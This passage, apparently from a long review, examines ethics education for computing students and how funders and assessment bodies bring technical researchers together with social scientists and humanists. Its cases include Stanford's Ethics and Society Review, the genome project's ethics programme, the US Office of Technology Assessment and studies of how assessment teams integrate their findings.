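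Nearly all of them had received some teaching in ethics. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements of universities that accounted for about 83 per cent of respondents. Of these universities, 56 per cent required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the rest required ethics units.

This does not show that the teaching failed. There was no comparison group of students who had gone without it, and they might have ranked ethics even lower. The sample was small and voluntary. Graduates in any subject may put pay first, particularly when jobs are scarce, and one respondent was ready to "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Someone's choice of employer also does not show how well they can assess a technology.

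Abdalla and colleagues also read the ethics syllabi at the six universities with the most respondents. Several used industry scandals as case studies, but only one addressed students as future employees with responsibilities of their own. While 22 per cent of students were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, students estimated that only 1 per cent of people in their field were. A junior engineer who expects colleagues to be indifferent has little reason to raise a concern, or to ask for a sociologist's help with it.

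The rest of the degree may weaken what ethics sessions teach. The sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges and reported in 2014 that their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their studies. Her measures included the importance they gave to professional responsibility and to understanding the consequences of technology. The results may not apply to computing, and some of the decline may reflect growing up. But Cech also found that students' commitments were related to what their programmes emphasised, which fits Hamming's view that students learn such things from how professors behave in every course. If so, a couple of ethics sessions have to compete with what students learn about real work over several years of other courses.

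### Who should do the teaching?

Deborah Raji, Morgan Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei criticised these reforms in 2021, after reviewing syllabi for courses on AI ethics. They argued that computing departments were teaching the subject without drawing on the disciplines that specialise in it. In their view, a short course that trains individual conscience encourages an engineer to see themselves as a "solitary saviour", and lets computer scientists claim social expertise that they "do not actually have in depth". Graduates of such a course may be harder to work with than those who never took one, because they no longer see why they would need a social scientist.

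Their remedy is to bring in law, policy and the views of people outside computing. They call this approach "transversal", a term Goetze finds obscure. They are clearer in rejecting the idea of a technologist who does all the technical and ethical work alone.

The criticism applies to some courses more than others. Weichert and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 technology ethics syllabi in which 58 per cent of the courses belonged at least partly to a computing department, but 40 courses had a teacher with a philosophy degree. Harvard's units depend on philosophers, and Toronto's team also included some. Raji and colleagues also worked from syllabi, which list what a course intends to cover, so they could not observe what students learned. Their claim that such teaching makes no noticeable difference to how students conduct research is therefore unsettled, and the gains at Toronto are weak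 evidence against it, since they concern attitudes.

Yet the Toronto gains are also compatible with their worry. On a scale that measures confidence in handling ethical issues, a student who feels able to manage alone scores higher. For technology assessment, the more valuable result might be a student who feels less sure, recognises that a question about arrest records needs a historian, and knows how to put it to one. None of the evaluations measured that. The researchers also did not have computing students assess a system together with students from another field and then judge the result.

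Harvard's "Privacy and Technology" course comes closest, since its mixed classes assess technologies in groups. Grosz and colleagues report how many students apply, but give no measure of what the future lawyers and engineers learn from each other.

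## Which ways of funding research bring the fields together?

Many computing students graduate without ever having worked on a project with a historian or a sociologist. If they do so later, a grant usually pays for it, and the funder can decide who must be on the team, when each member joins and what the team must do before the money arrives. Funders' measures have ranged from an extra page on the application form to a fixed share of a national programme, but funders have seldom checked whether the fields went on to work together.

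### A reserved share of the budget

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Part of its American budget was set aside for ethical, legal and social questions. Scholars used this money to study, for example, who should see the result of a genetic test and whether an insurer may act on it. They hoped to have answers before such tests became common.

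When a funder reserves money for social research, that research does not have to compete directly with laboratory science, whose reviewers may not know how to judge it. Scholars also avoid the lower success rate of proposals that mix distant fields. But the funder has to pool the money from many grants. Even at the genome project's top rate of 5 per cent, a $1 million computing grant would yield only $50,000, which would hardly pay one researcher for a year. The genome funders pooled the money and ran separate competitions for it, so a geneticist could work for years without meeting the people who studied the consequences.

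People still dispute how much the programme influenced policy. Its supporters note that in 1995 a working group attached to the programme recommended that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse people cover. Congress restricted the practice in employers' group plans the next year, and in 2008 passed a broader ban that also covered employers' decisions about staff. But patients' groups and members of Congress had campaigned for the 2008 law for more than a decade, so it is unclear how much the research contributed. A committee of the House of Representatives complained in 1992 that the programme had no reliable way to turn academic studies into policy, and called for an independent body to do it. A legislature that wants a technology assessment would face the same problem, because a scholar with a research grant is expected to publish but has no duty to answer its questions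 before a vote.

### Large mixed teams

Funders can also pay people from different fields to work on one project. Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, studied 62 collaborations that a US National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good results as other projects, and poor coordination did not appear to harm them more. However, projects whose leaders came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good results. Meeting in person made up for some of the difference.

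*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study, explains why. It examined 491 collaborations that the foundation had funded, recording how each team coordinated its work and whether it produced new knowledge, built tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between the lead researchers stood out as predictors of success. Teams spread over more universities did less of both and achieved less.

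Cummings and Kiesler then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that does not:

c = c′ + a × b

Cummings and Kiesler found that insufficient coordination explained why projects involving several universities had worse results. The total effect of one more university on a project's results is c, its effect on coordination is a, and the effect of coordination on results is b. The effect through coordination is ab, and the remaining effect, c − ab, is c′. Suppose that each extra university reduces a team's coordination activities by one (a = −1) and that each activity adds 0.2 of a result (b = 0.2). The effect through coordination is then −0.2. If the total effect is also −0.2, c′ is zero, and distance and differing rules have no separate effect.

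This is encouraging, because a team can change how it coordinates more easily than where its members live. But the data do not prove that more coordination would have rescued the weaker projects, since a team that is failing for some other reason may also stop holding meetings.

The finding about disciplines needs more caution when the partners are computing and the humanities. A count of disciplines is the same for a project that joins computer science to electrical engineering as for one that joins it to philosophy. Leahey's research on publishing found that the distance between fields mattered more than their number. The Values-in-Design Council had both difficulties, since its scholars and engineers came from distant fields and seldom met.

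A funder that insists on large teams also creates work for researchers. In a later essay on how science is organised, Cummings and Kiesler point out that a lead scientist must find people willing to join, possibly at the expense of their own research, and that everyone spends more time on proposals and on getting to know one another. Few scientists have training in management. One researcher told them that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the team from moving a piece of equipment to a partner university that needed it. Universities may also have different teaching calendars. A grant that requires several partners should therefore pay for coordination, including regular travel.

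Mixed teams can also bring in some members too late, which a list of members does not reveal. Burmeister, Norn and Abrahamsen (2017), in *How can we promote meaningful collaboration across scientific disciplines?*, report on a Copenhagen workshop of almost 80 researchers and policy staff. They write that the social sciences and humanities (SSH) often end up as "isolated appendices" to technical projects because SSH scholars join after others have chosen the research questions. They also cite a complaint that most calls for projects on society's large problems did not mention SSH.

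One of their Danish examples is more promising. Engineers at the Technical University of Denmark were developing tests to diagnose blood poisoning sooner, and from the beginning they wanted a partner who understood the market. Researchers from Copenhagen Business School joined them and were responsible for making sure that hospitals would buy the tests. Jens Geersbro, one of the business researchers, said that this alone would have been a consulting job, so the group also ran its own study of how the partners worked together. The business researchers thus avoided a pure service role, but their task in the project was to create demand for the tests, not to assess whether hospitals needed them.

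### A condition on technical grants

Mixed-team programmes do not reach computer scientists who apply for ordinary technical grants, and in 2020 Stanford University set out to reach them. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that the idea came from an email by the philosopher Debra Satz about a grant application of theirs that a funder had rejected. Satz remarked that university ethics committees consider risks to human subjects but ignore risks to society.

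The committees in question, called institutional review boards, approve American research on people. A federal rule tells them not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a project studies an algorithm and collects nothing from volunteers, many boards will not review it. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers that gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

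1. Researchers attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
2. The funder, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), judges scientific merit as usual. It passes on only the proposals that it wants to fund.
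3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the general area and the other brings a different perspective. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most, and decides which teams must reply.
5. Those teams answer the comments, which are anonymous. The panel's chairs handle the exchange by email, or in a meeting if the two sides are not converging.
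6. The panel sends HAI a recommendation. HAI keeps the final decision, but releases no money until the process is complete.

The first panels included an anthropologist, a historian, a philosopher and sociologists as well as computer scientists and medical researchers. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks.

#### What the panel did in its first year

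The panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the seed teams to reply, and eventually supported every project.

One large team wanted to build AI tutors. Panellists asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose children the data would represent. They also asked what the program would learn if its goal was to keep pupils engaged for a long time, since it might do best by concentrating on pupils who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting poorer pupils, who drop out more often. Obermeyer's group asked the same kind of question about the health-care score, but the panel could ask it before anyone had built the system. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors on diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity throughout.

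Other replies were weaker. A team from medicine and electrical engineering planned to detect stress in people at work without touching them. The team recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but its first statement promised little more than to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and a further exchange, the team agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this. This may influence other researchers, but it would not restrain a company that sold the device.

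The table shows the issues that researchers raised most often in the 35 seed proposals and the further issues that panellists added.

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the ordinary ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving the people affected in design and use | 13 | 8 |
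| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists found new problems in 26 of the 35 proposals. Researchers had thought about who was in their data more often than about who would suffer if the technology worked as planned. But panellists suggested ways to reduce a risk in only six proposals, and a possible collaborator in only two. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that the panellists, as academics, tended to behave like reviewers, although the organisers had wanted them to act as coaches.

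Panellists from different fields also disagreed. Sociologists sometimes treat a faulty method as an ethical problem because wrong conclusions can mislead public policy, and the panel had to discuss when it should count as one. Sometimes the engineers and scientists corrected the panel. When panellists asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, the researcher explained that sea levels do not rise more for communities close to an ice sheet than for others. The panellists accepted the answer, and the researcher praised them for responding like people instead of insisting that every box on a form be filled.

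#### Did it change the research?

In a survey of the seed-grant researchers, 58 per cent said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the first figure. The interval is wide because few researchers replied. The percentages fit 26 replies, 15 of them yes.

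Interviews with 16 grant holders suggest a more modest effect. Four could name something they had changed, and two of those changes were large. One engineer, working on buildings and well-being, was thinking of making privacy the main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. The remaining six reported no change, in one case because the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

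The researchers may have described the review too favourably. They might have hoped for money from the same institute again, and several of the people who ran the review also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review. The study did not compare their projects with similar ones that had no review, and it did not follow the projects long enough to see whether teams kept their promises.

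Even so, the review has an advantage over the NeurIPS impact statements, which authors wrote after finishing their research, because teams go through it while they can still change their plans. One engineer at Stanford recalled a team deciding to spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel.

#### Lessons from later rounds

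By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million of AI research. Stanford HAI (2024), a letter advising the National Science Foundation, reports that the panel's operators now give researchers a template with specific questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could happen if the tool fails. Researchers in the first year had asked for this kind of help, and one complained that the panel did not help them judge "how big the issues really are".

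The operators also found it more useful to examine a technology in a particular setting than in the abstract. For a proposed tool to diagnose certain cancers, they considered how insurers might use its results to refuse claims. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent.

In their most striking case, a team building a program to predict whether new chemicals were poisonous realised, from an example in the template's instructions, that someone could use the program to design poisons. The panel thought the team's proposed safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel voluntarily. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

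The operators recommend a simpler system than their own for a national funder. Applicants to the National Science Foundation already describe how their work may benefit society, so the foundation could ask about harm in the same place and add one or two reviewers who know the subject. This would cost less than a separate panel, but it might lose the exchange of letters in which the chemists and the tutoring team revised their plans.

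The European Union has shown that compulsory review can work on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics check required for every proposal in line for funding under the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Applicants completed a checklist and had to write a fuller account only if they declared an issue. At least two outside experts examined each proposal that needed full screening. At Stanford every applicant writes a statement, which matters if applicants tend to overlook the issues that panellists later find.

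The ESR makes a technical team listen to scholars from other fields before the work starts, but it does not make those scholars partners. A historian who comments on a proposal for two weeks has more influence than a lecturer who arrives at the end of a project, but the historian still has no share in the research and nothing to publish from it.

### Centres with joint leaders

Scholars of society need to help lead research if they are to help choose its questions. *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) proposed this. It was written for the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers on research priorities. One of the paper's four authors, Helen Nissenbaum, had led the Values-in-Design Council.

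They wanted the federal government to pay for large research centres led jointly by people from computing, the humanities and the social sciences. Engineers and natural scientists are used to big, long-term grants, whereas humanists usually get small ones for analysis and critique. A joint centre would put both on the same budget. The four also asked for smaller grants that required both leaders and staff to come from a mix of fields, and for awards longer than the usual two or three years, because they thought a culture changes slowly.

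Their other requests deal with obstacles that a research grant does not address. They recommended new measures of success that account for different publishing habits, summer schools for doctoral students from technical and other fields, and fellowships that train people in a second field. Summer support would also spare technical students from having to look for industry internships.

The proposal would address several of the Council's complaints. Scholars who share a centre with engineers could talk to them between formal meetings, and a long award would give newcomers the months they need to understand a technology. But if the joint leaders worked at three different universities, the penalty Cummings and Kiesler measured could return. They also observe that interdisciplinary centres seldom have the authority to appoint permanent professors and usually depend on temporary funding, so departments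 keep control over careers.

Initial steps had already brought the National Science Foundation's computing and social science divisions closer together. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues called these steps promising but said that the government had to do more, and for longer. They did not give a budget or report a trial.

### A fund from private donors

In 2017 four philanthropic donors, among them the Knight Foundation and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, put $26 million into one of the largest attempts to connect the fields, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, ran it until 2022. They wanted to connect people who knew how to build AI with people who understood its social, ethical and legal implications.

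The organisers aimed for a "Silicon Valley mindset", choosing projects quickly and with little formal procedure. About $14.5 million went to the two host institutions, $8.1 million to 29 awards for recipients whom the director and the hosts found through their own networks, and $750,000 to seven winners of an open competition. Quick decisions let applicants avoid reviewers who mark down proposals that combine fields, but they also favour people the organisers already know. Universities received 80 per cent of the money, and only 15 per cent of the 39 grant recipients were outside the United States.

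Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the consultancy Caribou Digital, evaluated the Initiative. They read over 200 documents, surveyed the recipients and held 30 interviews. Most projects mixed disciplines in some way, but often only through events, working groups and meetings. Few built collaboration into the research itself. A member of a team that studied AI in criminal justice said that people must be willing to learn each other's vocabulary and ways of thinking.

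One team that did combine fields was at the Oxford Internet Institute, where lawyers, ethicists and technologists worked together on European discrimination law and automated decisions. Amazon used their research to add bias tests to a product for its cloud customers, and publicly credited their paper. Another recipient, New York University's AI Now Institute, reported that the Canadian government had proposed to require impact assessments of automated decision systems while AI Now was contributing to its plans. The Initiative also supported an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. An organiser knew of "countless stories" of people who met there and later wrote a paper together, often across disciplines.

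Fourteen recipients gave examples of informing governments or companies, and 10 linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. These are mostly the recipients' own claims, and companies rarely confirm that outside research influenced them, so the true number could be higher or lower. The evaluators also picked 45 academic publications at random, of which 31 per cent had five citations or fewer and 33 per cent had at least 100.

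Nobody measured whether the Initiative's funding led computer scientists and social scientists to work together more, and interviewees disagreed about whether it had. Some were sure that a community for AI ethics now existed and that the two host institutions had helped to build it. Others saw a healthy field but thought that computer science and social science had not come together as hoped. Nobody had written down at the start how the grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct the Initiative's theory.

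They therefore recommend that future funders decide how to measure success before awarding any grants, define the purpose of the community, and perhaps limit the number of grants that go to one type of organisation or one country. The training was less lasting than the conference. The two hosts' courses on AI ethics appeared to have ended by the time of the evaluation, though several other universities had started their own.

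### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 moved American law towards something like Stanford's system. It directs the National Science Foundation to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it reviews proposals (UIDP, *Contemporary Concerns*, 2024). The foundation asked for advice on this in 2024, and Stanford's letter was one of the replies.

The government that took office in January 2025 had different priorities. That spring the foundation began cancelling grants it had already awarded, more than a thousand in all, and particularly targeted research on misinformation and diversity. In April the National Endowment for the Humanities also cancelled more than a thousand grants. Many researchers went to court. Cancellation hurts joint projects in a way that rejection does not, because the partners have already spent months learning to work together.

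Private funders and universities continued to support joint work, with varying requirements. In early 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals for its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute. It described the ideal project as one with leaders and research questions from both the humanities and AI. One of the institute's aims is to help humanities scholars use AI tools to get new results in their own subjects, so a computer scientist who joined without a research question would end up building software for someone else.

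Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* turns a similar preference into a rule by accepting only teams with at least one leader from the humanities or social sciences and one from a technical field. This rule guarantees that both kinds of leader are named on the application, but a team can meet it by recruiting someone in the last week. A requirement to include a question from each field, as Schmidt Sciences prefers, is harder to meet at short notice.

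Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still sends proposals through both a scientific review and an ethics and society review. The institute's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* also provides a way to check on teams after they have started. A winning team receives up to $500,000 in the first year, then competes for up to $2 million more through a progress report, a public presentation and a private interview. Before releasing a second payment, a funder that paid in stages like this could ask each partner what the other had changed about the project.

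In Britain, the main scheme of this kind is BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides). The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds it and the University of Edinburgh leads it, with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute as partners. Because the money comes from a humanities council, humanities scholars do not have to wait for an engineering project to invite them. BRAID has paid for fellowships that place arts and humanities researchers with companies and public bodies, where they can see how people use AI at work. Like the embedded scholars in the American network projects, the fellows depend on their hosts for access.

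The European Union has the most ambitious requirement. The law behind Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, calls for SSH to be included throughout, and many calls on technical subjects require applicants to involve SSH experts. This reaches engineers who would never apply to a humanities fund. The European Commission has monitored such rules largely by counting SSH partners and their share of the money. These figures can show whether a consortium left SSH scholars out, but not whether a sociologist helped to choose the problem or only wrote the isolated appendix that Burmeister and colleagues describe. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, almost twice the size of the present one.

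## What makes a joint technology assessment useful?

A joint technology assessment can be useful in at least three ways: decision-makers use it, it leads to changes in the technology, or it helps people understand the subject better. Counting the social scientists on a project does not tell a funder whether any of these happened. The study of the health-care score was useful in all three ways. Regulators acted on it, the manufacturer helped to build a fairer model, and people who build risk scores learned to question their targets.

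Most assessments do less, and an assessment can be useful in one way but not in others. A parliament may read a report closely and still vote as it would have anyway. A company may drop a feature for fear of bad publicity without learning what was wrong with it.

### Tracing the effects of an assessment

The TAMI project (Technology Assessment. Methods and Impact) tried to work out which effects an assessment can reasonably have. The European Commission funded it, institutes from across Europe took part, and the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German institute, published the results. The project's members defined impact as any change in what people know, think or do in a debate about a technology. They preferred "impact" to "success" and "resonance" because it requires that the assessment made a difference. An institute may call itself a success if its clients are satisfied, or merely because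 it still exists, and a report has resonance if a newspaper mentions it.

They drew on their own experience and published cases to list 21 roles that an assessment can play, sorted by the kind of change and by whether the change concerns the technology, society or policy. The table gives one example of each combination.

| Subject | People learn something | People change their opinions | People act |
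|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | They get an overview of the likely consequences | Politicians put a new topic on their agenda | The government starts a programme to study the problem further |
| Society | They see which groups are in conflict, and why | Opponents begin to talk to each other | The government opens a wider public debate |
| Policy | They find out how well existing policies work | Politicians consider a wider range of concerns | Parliament passes a new law |

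If a parliament orders an assessment of face recognition in police cameras, its members might learn how often the software misidentifies people. Police officers and civil liberties groups on the project's panel might find a compromise. A law requiring a warrant would be the most visible effect but probably the least likely.

The TAMI members expected assessments to produce new knowledge more often than new laws, because politicians weigh findings against their interests and alliances and consult many other sources. Earlier interview studies had found that policymakers use assessments to see how a problem connects with others, and seldom treat them as instructions. A good assessment can make a decision harder by raising uncertainties and points of view that a politician could otherwise have ignored. Some effects come before the report, because discussing which question to study can change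 a client's idea of the problem.

The definition is so broad that almost any report somebody read attentively would count as having had an impact, and institutes that depend on public money have a reason to favor such a definition. But counting only new laws would be too strict, because it would leave out assessments that persuaded a government not to regulate a technology.

### Relevant, credible and legitimate

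Because the effects of advice are hard to trace, researchers also ask what advice needs in order to have an effect. A common answer, from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), is that it must be salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient, or relevant, if it answers a question that decision-makers face at the time. It is credible if they find the evidence and reasoning sound. It is legitimate if the people concerned believe that those who produced it treated their interests and values fairly.

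Cash and colleagues drew on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that people on different sides of a boundary judge the three qualities differently, and that boundaries between disciplines need managing as well as the one between science and politics. In the police camera case, an engineer might find the report credible because of its large test set. A lawyer might want to know how courts had treated such evidence, and residents of a heavily policed district might ask whether anyone had consulted them.

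Improving one quality can damage another. Six more months of testing would make the report more credible, but parliament might vote before it is finished. Inviting both police officers and campaigners makes the process fairer, but each side may distrust a report that the other helped to write. Each quality may also have a minimum level below which strength in the others cannot make up for the weakness.

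A report can pass this test and still be wrong, since the test depends on what the report's users believe. The cases also come from farming, fishing, water and weather, where the same problems return every year and advisers get repeated chances to earn trust. Software, by contrast, may change before a requested assessment is published.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The fullest record of an institution trying to be relevant, credible and legitimate at once comes from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the Congressional Research Service, which supplies research to members of Congress, puts its output at about 750 publications. The office described its method in *The Assessment Process*:

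1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether the study should go ahead.
3. The office's own staff did the research and wrote the report, and hired contractors for particular analyses.
4. An advisory panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts.
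5. Outside experts reviewed the report, and the board saw it before release.

The committee's request helped make a study relevant, outside review made it more credible, and the balanced board and the panel were meant to make it legitimate. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops. The office sought a wide range of views on each panel and did not ask the members to agree, so an engineer and a campaigner could both improve a report without signing a compromise. The staff kept responsibility for every conclusion, so they could overrule a panel member.

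### The office's study of its own work

In 1992 the director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked five members of staff to examine how well the office analysed policy. They reviewed 18 reports for *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an unusually frank internal document. Programme managers had chosen the reports as examples of good work, two from each of the nine programmes, so the office's average report was probably weaker. The five also interviewed congressional staff and asked four former congressional staff members to evaluate 12 reports.

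A typical project had four people, including its director. Natural scientists or engineers directed half of the 18 projects. Two thirds of the teams included a social or policy scientist, a third included a lawyer and a sixth an economist. This is a much broader mix than in today's technical papers on AI, most of which have only computer scientists as authors.

The reviewers scored each report from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

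| What the reviewers scored | Average |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the problem, its background and the findings | 3.8 |
| Ease of reading | 3.4 |
| Analysis of the groups affected | 3.0 |
| Options for Congress | 2.8 |

The third score is disappointing because most of the teams included social scientists, who study effects on different groups. The reviewers compared scores by type of report but not by type of team, so the figures cannot show whether mixed teams did better than others.

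The options were the weakest part, although they should draw on all the fields at once. An option to subsidise a technology, for example, has technical, economic and political consequences. Eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of what their options would achieve or cost. When the reviewers asked project directors how they had arrived at the options, they usually cited brainstorming among the staff or the "project director sitting and thinking". Congressional staff thought a list of unanalysed options was hardly worth printing. Of the 13 congressional staff the reviewers asked, four found the options more useful than the explanation of the problem, four preferred the explanation and five wanted both.

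The reports took 26 months on average and a Congress lasts two years, so some members who had wanted a study could have left office before it appeared. Two studies were much faster. One on the exploration of the Moon and Mars took about six months, and one on car fuel economy took 15. Both had experienced directors who already knew something about the subject. Congress sometimes passed laws that drew on reports up to five years old, so a late report could still be useful.

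The reports averaged 254 pages. Between eight and ten of the 18 had no index (the study's counts are inconsistent), which made it harder to find one fact before a hearing. Congressional staff usually had time to read only the summary.

*Critical Connections*, one of the three reports that the reviewers praised as good from beginning to end, was about digital technology. It explained how new communications technology was changing American society and blurring the line between domestic and international networks, then set out options for five areas of policy. It warned that if Congress did not act, technical change and entrenched interests would decide the outcome. The study took about three years, which is long for a report urging prompt action.

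The reviewers also pointed out that, contrary to a belief within the office, the law did not forbid recommendations. Seven of the 18 reports made them, openly or by implication, and the reviewers thought the evidence in three reports was strong enough to justify doing so. One former project director thought no report could be "too even-handed", because Congress already had plenty of advice from advocates, while another thought the search for balance kept the office from being an agent of change. Most congressional staff advised caution, and one former staff member warned that the office would lose its support in Congress if it gained a reputation for bias.

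### Why Congress closed it

Congress withdrew the office's funding in 1995, during a drive to reduce the size of government. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics said that the office was slow and costly, that some of its reports were biased, and that it served a narrow group of members and duplicated the work of other bodies. Supporters said its reports were balanced and authoritative and had helped shape laws on energy, health care, national security and the environment.

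The staff study supports some of the criticism. The reports were slow, and the reviewers found lapses of objectivity, most of them minor, in more than a third of the sample. An outside expert had also complained that the office's options usually involved more federal action. Only about three of the 18 reports included an option that would reduce the government's role. Members who wanted a smaller government could reasonably have seen this as bias, though the study cannot show that it lost the office any votes.

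The office's closure is weak evidence that its reports were not useful. Congress evidently still wanted assessments. It never repealed the law that created the office, and from 2002 it directed its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to assess technologies instead. GAO had completed 16 assessments by 2019, when it announced plans to increase its science and technology analysts from 49 to 140. That same year the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive the old office, but the final budget left the money out. An assessment office can help many committees and still have too few defenders when money is short. An institute's survival does not prove that its work is useful either, since politicians have little reason to close an office that never troubles them.

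### Four ways to combine the fields' findings

The office's study recorded who was on each team but included little about how they combined their findings. Doing so is still difficult. The *Final Report Summary* of EST-Frame, a European project on emerging technologies, observes that assessments take different disciplinary perspectives, may give governments different advice and are seldom integrated.

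The most detailed research on the subject dates from the 1970s. For *Development of Frameworks for Integrating the Disciplinary Components of Technology Assessments* (1978), Rossini, Porter, Kelly and Chubin studied all 24 broad assessments that had each received at least $120,000 from the National Science Foundation. They interviewed 58 participants and identified four ways of combining knowledge from different fields. Most projects mixed several of these, and very few had chosen one deliberately.

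An invented example shows how they differ. An education ministry wants to know whether a computer program should mark 100,000 school essays a year. Teachers now mark them for £5 each, or £500,000 in all, and the program would cost £100,000. An economist working alone would report a saving of £400,000. The team also has a lawyer, a sociologist and a computer scientist, and each knows something that affects this figure:

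- The lawyer knows that pupils may demand a second mark from a teacher, which costs £10.
- The sociologist expects schools to coach pupils to write whatever the program rewards.
- The computer scientist knows that the program learned from older essays and may misjudge coached ones.

Coaching would therefore cause errors, errors would cause appeals, and appeals would reduce the saving.

In group learning, each member drafts a section, the whole team criticises it, and somebody else rewrites it. If the lawyer rewrites the section on the program's errors, the computer scientist has to explain them until the lawyer can write about them correctly. After a few rounds everyone understands how coaching affects the cost. The assessment loses depth, because any analysis that only one member can follow is left out of the final text. Rossini and colleagues thought this method suited projects of up to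 about six person-years, because the constant meetings become unmanageable in larger ones.

**A shared model.** The team builds one representation of the problem, and each member supplies information for it. Here it could be an equation:

S = 400,000 − 1,000,000a

S is the yearly saving in pounds and a is the share of pupils who appeal. The ministry saves £300,000 a year if 10 per cent appeal and nothing if 40 per cent do. To use the model, the team has to ask how many pupils will appeal, which nobody had to consider before. But the sociologist may have only interviews, so the team might have to invent a value for a. The equation also leaves out the possibility that children learn to write for a machine.

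In negotiation among experts, each member writes a full expert analysis, then meets the others where their subjects overlap. The sociologist describes how schools are likely to coach pupils. The computer scientist tests the program on coached essays and gives the new error rate to the lawyer, who revises the forecast of appeals. The economist then recalculates the saving. Nobody rewrites work they do not understand, so the analysis keeps its depth. But researchers must let people from other fields change their conclusions, and their training does not prepare them for this. None of the 24 projects relied mainly on negotiation.

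In integration by the leader, each member reports to the project leader, who combines the findings. The leader has to notice that a remark about schools in one report changes a cost in another. Otherwise, the leader may print a saving of £400,000 in one chapter and a warning about coaching in the next without connecting the two. Rossini and colleagues considered this approach workable for a study of one or two person-years but inadequate for anything large.

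They recommended that the team learn together while describing the technology and its setting, negotiate while analysing its effects, and do both when it turns to policy. They also advised going through the whole assessment about three times. The first version should take only a few weeks, since its purpose is to find out what the study needs to cover.

### What the better-integrated projects had in common

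Two members of the research team read each project's report and rated from 1 to 5 how well it joined its parts. Neither had interviewed anyone from that project. The table gives the average rating by type of leader and by pattern of communication in the project's final phase. Rossini and colleagues could not classify every project.

| How the team worked | Projects | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
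| Leader encouraged everyone to take part in decisions | 10 | 3.27 |
| Leader decided almost everything | 7 | 2.14 |
| Leader left the team to itself | 3 | 1.93 |
| All members talked to one another at the end | 4 | 3.80 |
| Some members talked to one another | 8 | 3.25 |
| Members talked mainly to the leader | 9 | 1.92 |

The difference in communication is the clearest result, and it fits Cummings and Kiesler's later findings on coordination. People who had reported only to a leader also complained of being treated unprofessionally under this arrangement.

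Two results surprised the researchers. Teams whose members came from more distant fields wrote better-integrated reports, with a correlation of 0.50. Projects led by people with broad or mixed backgrounds averaged only 2.32, while the three led by social scientists or economists averaged 4.00. The researchers suggested that obviously diverse teams realise they must work at integration. They also warned that the sample was small, and that leaders who can combine several fields themselves may not be better at combining other people's work.

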